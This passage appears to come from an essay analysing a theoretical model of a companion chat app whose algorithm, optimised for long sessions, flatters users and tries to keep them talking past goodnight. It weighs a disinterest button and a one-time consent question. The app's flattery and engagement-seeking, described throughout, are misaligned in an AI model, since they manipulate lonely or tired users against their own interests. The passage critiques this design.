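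Shirali then gives users a button that signals disinterest at a small cost. With a cost of 1 and the values above, the threshold falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. The button helps because she no longer has to refuse every flattering conversation to show her preference. But the algorithm is still optimized for long sessions, and it responds to the button only because users who press it also turn flattery down slightly more than half the time. If she pressed it every night and then talked for 40 minutes anyway, the algorithm would not change.

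The model is theoretical, and it assumes that users know what they find rewarding and that their interests stay fixed during a session. If the app had changed what the woman finds rewarding, she might use the same button to ask for more flattery. The model also assumes that the deliberate part of the mind reflects a person's true interests. Friedman's example of the woman who disapproves of her own reluctance to wash the dishes gives reason to doubt that it always does.

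Even so, the result is a reason not to take silence for approval. In real life, refusing the app is hardest for people who have nobody else to talk to that evening, and looking ahead is hardest when they are tired or upset. The app is also most likely to have influenced these people, so the company will probably make its worst mistakes about them if it treats everyone who hasn't objected as having endorsed their preference.

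The company could instead reduce the effort required of users. It could ask each user once, on a quiet afternoon, whether the app may try to keep her talking when she says goodnight, and then follow her answer until she changes it. She would have to make the effort only once, rather than every evening when she finds it hardest. The company would have to accept shorter sessions.
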